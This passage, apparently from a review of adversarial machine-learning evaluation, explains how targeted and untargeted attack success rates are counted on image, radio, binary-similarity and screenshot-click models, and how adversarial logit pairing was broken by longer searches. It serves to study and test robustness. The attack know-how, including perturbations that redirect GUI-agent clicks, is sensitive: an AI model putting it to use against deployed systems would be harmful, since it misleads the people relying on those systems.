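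MultiTargeted, BETA, AutoAttack's targeted component and opportunistic target selection combine a targeted loss with an untargeted test. *STROKE* (2026), a black-box attack that paints strokes on an image, uses a targeted test in its targeted mode. It draws a random target class for each image, raises that class's probability and counts a success only when the classifier ranks the target first.

Pairing an untargeted loss with a targeted test never produces a false success, but the failure rate is a poor measure of the classifier's robustness. Suppose an untargeted attack fools a ten-class model on every image, and the evaluator compares each result with a target drawn at random from the nine wrong labels. The expected success rate is one in nine, whichever wrong labels the attack produced. On ImageNet it is one in 999, so a model that the attack fools every time would appear almost immune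 to targeted attacks.

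## Reporting and reading success rates

A success rate is the number of successes divided by the number of attempts, and papers differ in how they count both. The simplest safeguard is to sort every attacked input by whether the classifier gives the true class, the target class, or another wrong class.

Suppose a classifier gets 800 of 1,000 test images right. An evaluator attacks all 1,000, each with a target that differs from its true class, and every altered image stays within the budget. The (invented) results are:

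| | Correct | Wrong, but not the target | Target | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right before the attack | 200 | 520 | 80 | 800 |
| Wrong before the attack | 0 | 190 | 10 | 200 |
| All images | 200 | 710 | 90 | 1,000 |

The untargeted rate is high and the targeted rate is low, but the exact figures depend on which images the evaluator counts.

| Successes counted | Divided by | Untargeted | Targeted |
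|---|---|---|---|
| Among all images | all 1,000 | 80.0% | 9.0% |
| Among images right before the attack | those 800 | 75.0% | 10.0% |
| Among images right before the attack | all 1,000 | 60.0% | 8.0% |
| Among images right before the attack | the 600 that became wrong | 100% | 13.3% |

Leaving out the 200 images that the model already misclassified lowers the untargeted success rate and raises the targeted one. All 200 count as untargeted successes, although the attack may have contributed nothing, while only 10 of them have the target label.

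Papers on defences often report accuracy under attack instead, even when the attack is targeted. Here that accuracy is 20 percent. It doesn't separate the 710 images given some other wrong label from the 90 given the target label, so a reader can't recover the targeted rate from it. If a paper publishes counts like those in the first table, readers can work out any of these rates.

### Three recent definitions

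*Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests attacks on classifiers that identify ten radio transmitters by how small hardware flaws distort their signals. The budget is the power of the perturbation relative to the signal. At −30 decibels, or one thousandth of the signal's power, untargeted PGD cut a convolutional network's accuracy from 97.6 to 5.2 percent. At the same budget, PGD aimed at device 7 produced that label for only 21.3 percent of signals.

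Both formulas divide by the total number of test signals, and the targeted one includes signals that device 7 really sent. If each device sent a tenth of the signals, a perfect classifier would produce a targeted success rate of 10 percent with no attack. If device 7's own signals all kept their label, the attack changed only about 12.6 percent of the other devices' signals to device 7.

The same problem can make the targeted rate higher than the untargeted rate. Ma and colleagues also tested a universal perturbation, a single pattern added to every signal, and its untargeted success rate levelled off at 90 percent. They explain that a strong pattern makes the classifier assign every signal to one device, which is correct for the signals from that device. If that device were also the target, their formulas would give a targeted rate of 100 percent and an untargeted rate of 90 percent. Leaving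 out the target device's own signals would make both rates 100 percent.

The gap between the two rates also depends on the budget. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* finds that reaching a chosen label takes only modestly more L2 distortion than causing any error, and that the extra amount shrinks as images get larger. The gap in success rates can still be wide. If every image needed a change of 1.0 for any error and 1.2 for the chosen label, a budget of 1.1 would give an untargeted rate of 100 percent and a targeted rate of zero. The radio classifier seems to have been harder to push to a chosen label, since tripling the perturbation's power to −25 decibels raised the targeted rate only to 71.6 percent.

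Some classifiers have a fourth outcome. *Attacking the First-Principle* (Sauger, Marion and colleagues, 2026) covers programs that judge whether two compiled functions are similar. The attacker rewrites a function so that it still does its job but resembles a chosen target function. The classifier decides separately whether the rewritten function matches the original and whether it matches the target. The table gives the share of each outcome for three of the paper's eight classifiers (rounding makes one column add up to 101).

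| Outcome | Matches original | Matches target | Trex | HermesSim | Zeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | yes | no | 4% | 10% | 5% |
| Confusion | yes | yes | 50% | 41% | 12% |
| Evasion | no | no | 11% | 26% | 9% |
| Mimicry | no | yes | 36% | 23% | 74% |

Sauger and colleagues count only mimicry as a targeted success. Their written definition of the success rate is the share of rewritten functions that the classifier labels as the target, which would be 86 percent for Trex. Their formula also requires that the classifier no longer match the rewritten function to the original, which gives 36 percent. The stricter version makes sense for an attacker who wants to hide a function, because the function isn't hidden if the classifier still matches it to the original.

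They also test searches that return the K most similar functions. An attack then succeeds if the target is among the K results and the original isn't. For a classifier called Asm2vec, increasing K from 1 to 10 lowers the success rate from 70 to 46 percent, because the original often appears in the longer list too. For Trex, the same change raises the rate from 18 to 57 percent.

In *MissClick*, Ran and Zhao (2026) attacked two models that read a screenshot and an instruction and then output the coordinates of a click. An untargeted attack succeeds if the click lands outside the box around the correct button or field. A targeted attack succeeds if it lands inside the box around another element, which they drew at random from those that don't overlap the correct one. They count an output with no readable coordinates as an untargeted success and a targeted failure, so an attack that only garbled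 the output would score 100 percent for untargeted success and zero for targeted success. This hardly affected their results, because every output from their two main attacks was readable.

With an L∞ budget of 16/255, the rates were:

| Model | Untargeted | Tasks | Targeted | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OS-Atlas | 75.1% | 1,071 | 44.9% | 769 |
| UGround | 72.9% | 1,123 | 62.7% | 801 |

The model solved all of these tasks before the attack, but the targeted set leaves out screenshots with no suitable second element. The two rates for a model therefore can't be compared directly. For UGround, the targeted set leaves out 322 tasks and keeps 801. If the untargeted attack had succeeded on all 322, its rate on the other 801 would be 62.0 percent, slightly below the targeted rate. If all its failures were among the 322, its rate on the other 801 would be 100 percent.

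The untargeted rate on the shared tasks is probably near the published one. Adjusting the untargeted rates to the targeted set's mix of desktop, web and mobile tasks gives about 74 percent for OS-Atlas and 72 percent for UGround. The paper could have settled this by reporting the untargeted rate on the shared tasks.

### Trying the input on a second model

An image that gets the target label on one network may get a different wrong label on another, because the networks' class boundaries differ. If the target is "ship" and an altered photograph of a cat is labelled "ship" by the first network and "dog" by the second, the attack transfers as an untargeted success but not as a targeted one. An evaluator therefore has to count both kinds of success again using the second network's labels.

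Early reports didn't always do this. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, built images with a targeted attack on their own ImageNet network, using random targets, and tested them on a network with an earlier defence. The new images reduced that network's accuracy under transfer attacks from 66.6 percent to 47.1 percent. The paper reports only the accuracy, so it's unclear how many of the errors had the target label.

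Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) benchmark both targeted and untargeted attacks in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*. They took 1,000 ImageNet-style images, each supplied with a fixed target label, generated adversarial versions on a ResNet-50 with an L∞ budget of 16/255, and tested these on twelve other models. The table shows two attacks that transform the image before computing each gradient. BSR shuffles and rotates blocks of the image, and L2T learns which transformations to combine.

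| Attack | Second model | Untargeted | Targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| BSR | VGG-16 | 96.8% | 27.2% |
| BSR | ViT | 54.3% | 4.4% |
| L2T | VGG-16 | 95.1% | 80.5% |
| L2T | ViT | 63.2% | 41.5% |
| L2T | Visformer | 88.0% | 93.6% |
| L2T | an adversarially trained network | 48.6% | 0.2% |

Both attacks reached the target on every image on the ResNet-50 itself, so BSR's success rate of only 27.2 percent on VGG-16 means that most of its successful attacks didn't transfer. The choice of attack matters as much as the goal, since L2T reached the target on VGG-16 about three times as often as BSR.

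The two columns come from separate runs, with 10 steps for the untargeted attacks and 300 for the targeted ones. This explains the Visformer row, which looks impossible because every image with the target label is also an error, so targeted success in a single run can't exceed untargeted success. The differences between the columns therefore reflect both the attack's goal and the much longer targeted search, which probably makes the gap between the two goals look smaller than it is.

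The 48.6 percent in the last row is probably mostly the network's ordinary mistakes. The benchmark's printed formula counts wrong labels over all images, including images the network mislabeled before the attack. A basic iterative attack that fools ViT only 7.5 percent of the time scores 39.7 percent on this network.

That formula has no targeted version, so readers have to work out how Wang and colleagues scored the targeted runs. Eight of the nine methods in the same table have targeted rates of 0.2 percent or less on this network. Wang and colleagues must have checked for the target label in those runs, because a network that gets so many images wrong could hardly have an error rate that low under attack. The ninth method, OPS, has a targeted rate of 45.2 percent, and they may have scored that row with the untargeted test by mistake.

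Click attacks show a similar gap between untargeted and targeted success. Images that Ran and Zhao built on OS-Atlas moved UGround's click out of the correct box in 17.0 percent of cases and into the attacker's chosen box in 3.4 percent. For images built on UGround and tested on OS-Atlas, the rates were 38.6 and 8.7 percent. The untargeted and targeted rates again come from different task sets.

Transfer adds another possible denominator. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) defines the transfer rate as a conditional probability, counting only inputs that succeeded on the first model. Suppose a targeted attack reaches its target on 100 of 1,000 images on the first model, and 50 of those also get the target label on the second. The conditional rate is 50 percent, but the attacker has only 50 working images from 1,000 attempts. The paper uses the conditional rate because the alternative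 also depends on both models' accuracy and on how well the attack did on the first model. That's reasonable for studying transfer, but an attacker's chance of success is the rate over all attempts.

### A defence that a longer search broke

Kannan and colleagues proposed adversarial logit pairing, a defence that adds a training penalty for differences between the logits for an image and its adversarially altered version. They reported 27.9 percent accuracy on ImageNet under white-box attack with a budget of 16/255, compared with 3.9 percent for adversarial training alone.

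Every attack behind these figures was targeted, at either a random class or the least likely one, and took at most ten steps. Kannan and colleagues used targeted attacks because published advice warned that untargeted attacks on ImageNet can succeed through trivial confusions between dog breeds. In *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) replied that this advice, which Athalye had co-written, was meant for judging attacks, not for showing that a defence is secure.

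Engstrom and colleagues attacked a released model with up to 1,000 steps. Later that year, *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2018) tested another released model, fine-tuned on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller image dataset. Every row below uses the same budget.

| Model and source | Goal | Search | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreleased ImageNet model, Kannan and colleagues | targeted | up to 10 steps | 27.9% |
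| Released ImageNet model, Engstrom and colleagues | targeted | up to 1,000 steps | 0.6% |
| Same released ImageNet model | untargeted | up to 1,000 steps | 0.1% |
| Released Tiny ImageNet model, Mosbach and colleagues | targeted | 10 steps, 1 start | 31.8% |
| Same Tiny ImageNet model | targeted | 400 steps, 1 start | 10.0% |
| Same Tiny ImageNet model | targeted | 400 steps, 100 starts | 3.6% |

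The longer search may not explain the whole fall from 27.9 to 0.6 percent, because the models differ. Kannan and colleagues acknowledged the new result and said that their own figures came from models they hadn't released. The Tiny ImageNet rows are a cleaner test because the model and the goal stay the same. In those rows, a stronger search (more steps, a larger step size and more starting points) lowered accuracy by 28.2 points.

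Changing the goal to untargeted lowered the ImageNet model's accuracy by only another 0.5 points, but accuracy was already down to 0.6 percent and could hardly have fallen further. None of these comparisons included a ten-step untargeted attack on the original model, so they don't prove that the goal is unimportant when testing a defence.

Low accuracy under a targeted attack doesn't always mean that the attack reached its targets, because images can be given other wrong labels. In the targeted run on the ImageNet model, accuracy was 0.6 percent and the attack reached its target on 98.6 percent of images. If both figures cover the same images, the remaining 0.8 percent were given some other wrong label.

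Kannan and colleagues trained on targeted examples, which Engstrom's group suspected was a weakness. Mosbach's group confirmed that training on untargeted attacks gave higher accuracy under attack. Adding logit pairing to full adversarial training on targeted examples raised accuracy under the strongest attack from 16.3 to 16.5 percent but lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 41.2 to 37.0 percent.

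### When a paper reports only part of the result

If a paper gives only an untargeted success rate, the share of those same adversarial images that the model assigns to any particular target label can't be higher than that rate, and it could be zero. A new attack aimed at the target might exceed that rate, as L2T did on Visformer.

If a paper reports only a targeted rate, readers can treat it as a lower bound on the untargeted rate for the same images, provided no target equals the true class. This bound is enough to show that an attack works. A low targeted rate, however, is weak evidence that a defence works. The classifier in the opening example had a targeted rate of 9 percent but was wrong on 80 percent of the images.

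A loss curve is harder to interpret without a success rate. In Ran and Zhao's failed targeted attacks on OS-Atlas, the median probability of the target digits, weighted toward the leading digits, was 0.86, not far below the 0.93 for successful attacks. Yet the median failed click landed about half a screen from the centre of the target. As with captions, the program computes each digit's probability as if the model had already produced the earlier target digits, but when the model generates the digits itself, one wrong leading digit can move the click a long way.

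Some loss plots let readers judge success. Engstrom and colleagues mark the step at which the attack first succeeded. Mosbach and colleagues plot the losses from 10,000 random starts on handwritten digits, with a line at ln 10 (about 2.303). Above that line, a ten-class classifier must be wrong. For some digits, the loss passed the line only from a good starting point. If a curve is still improving at its last step, a longer search might find more successes.

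To interpret a margin, a reader needs to know which classes it compares and whether it is an average. Weng and colleagues plot the target's average lead over the 20 strongest other classes. A target that trails one of these classes by 1 and leads the other 19 by 5 each has an average lead of 4.7, but the classifier still predicts the class ahead of it. Weng and colleagues compute their margins on the network used to build the images, and they measure the targeted success rate on VGG-16 separately to find out how often a second network predicts the target label.
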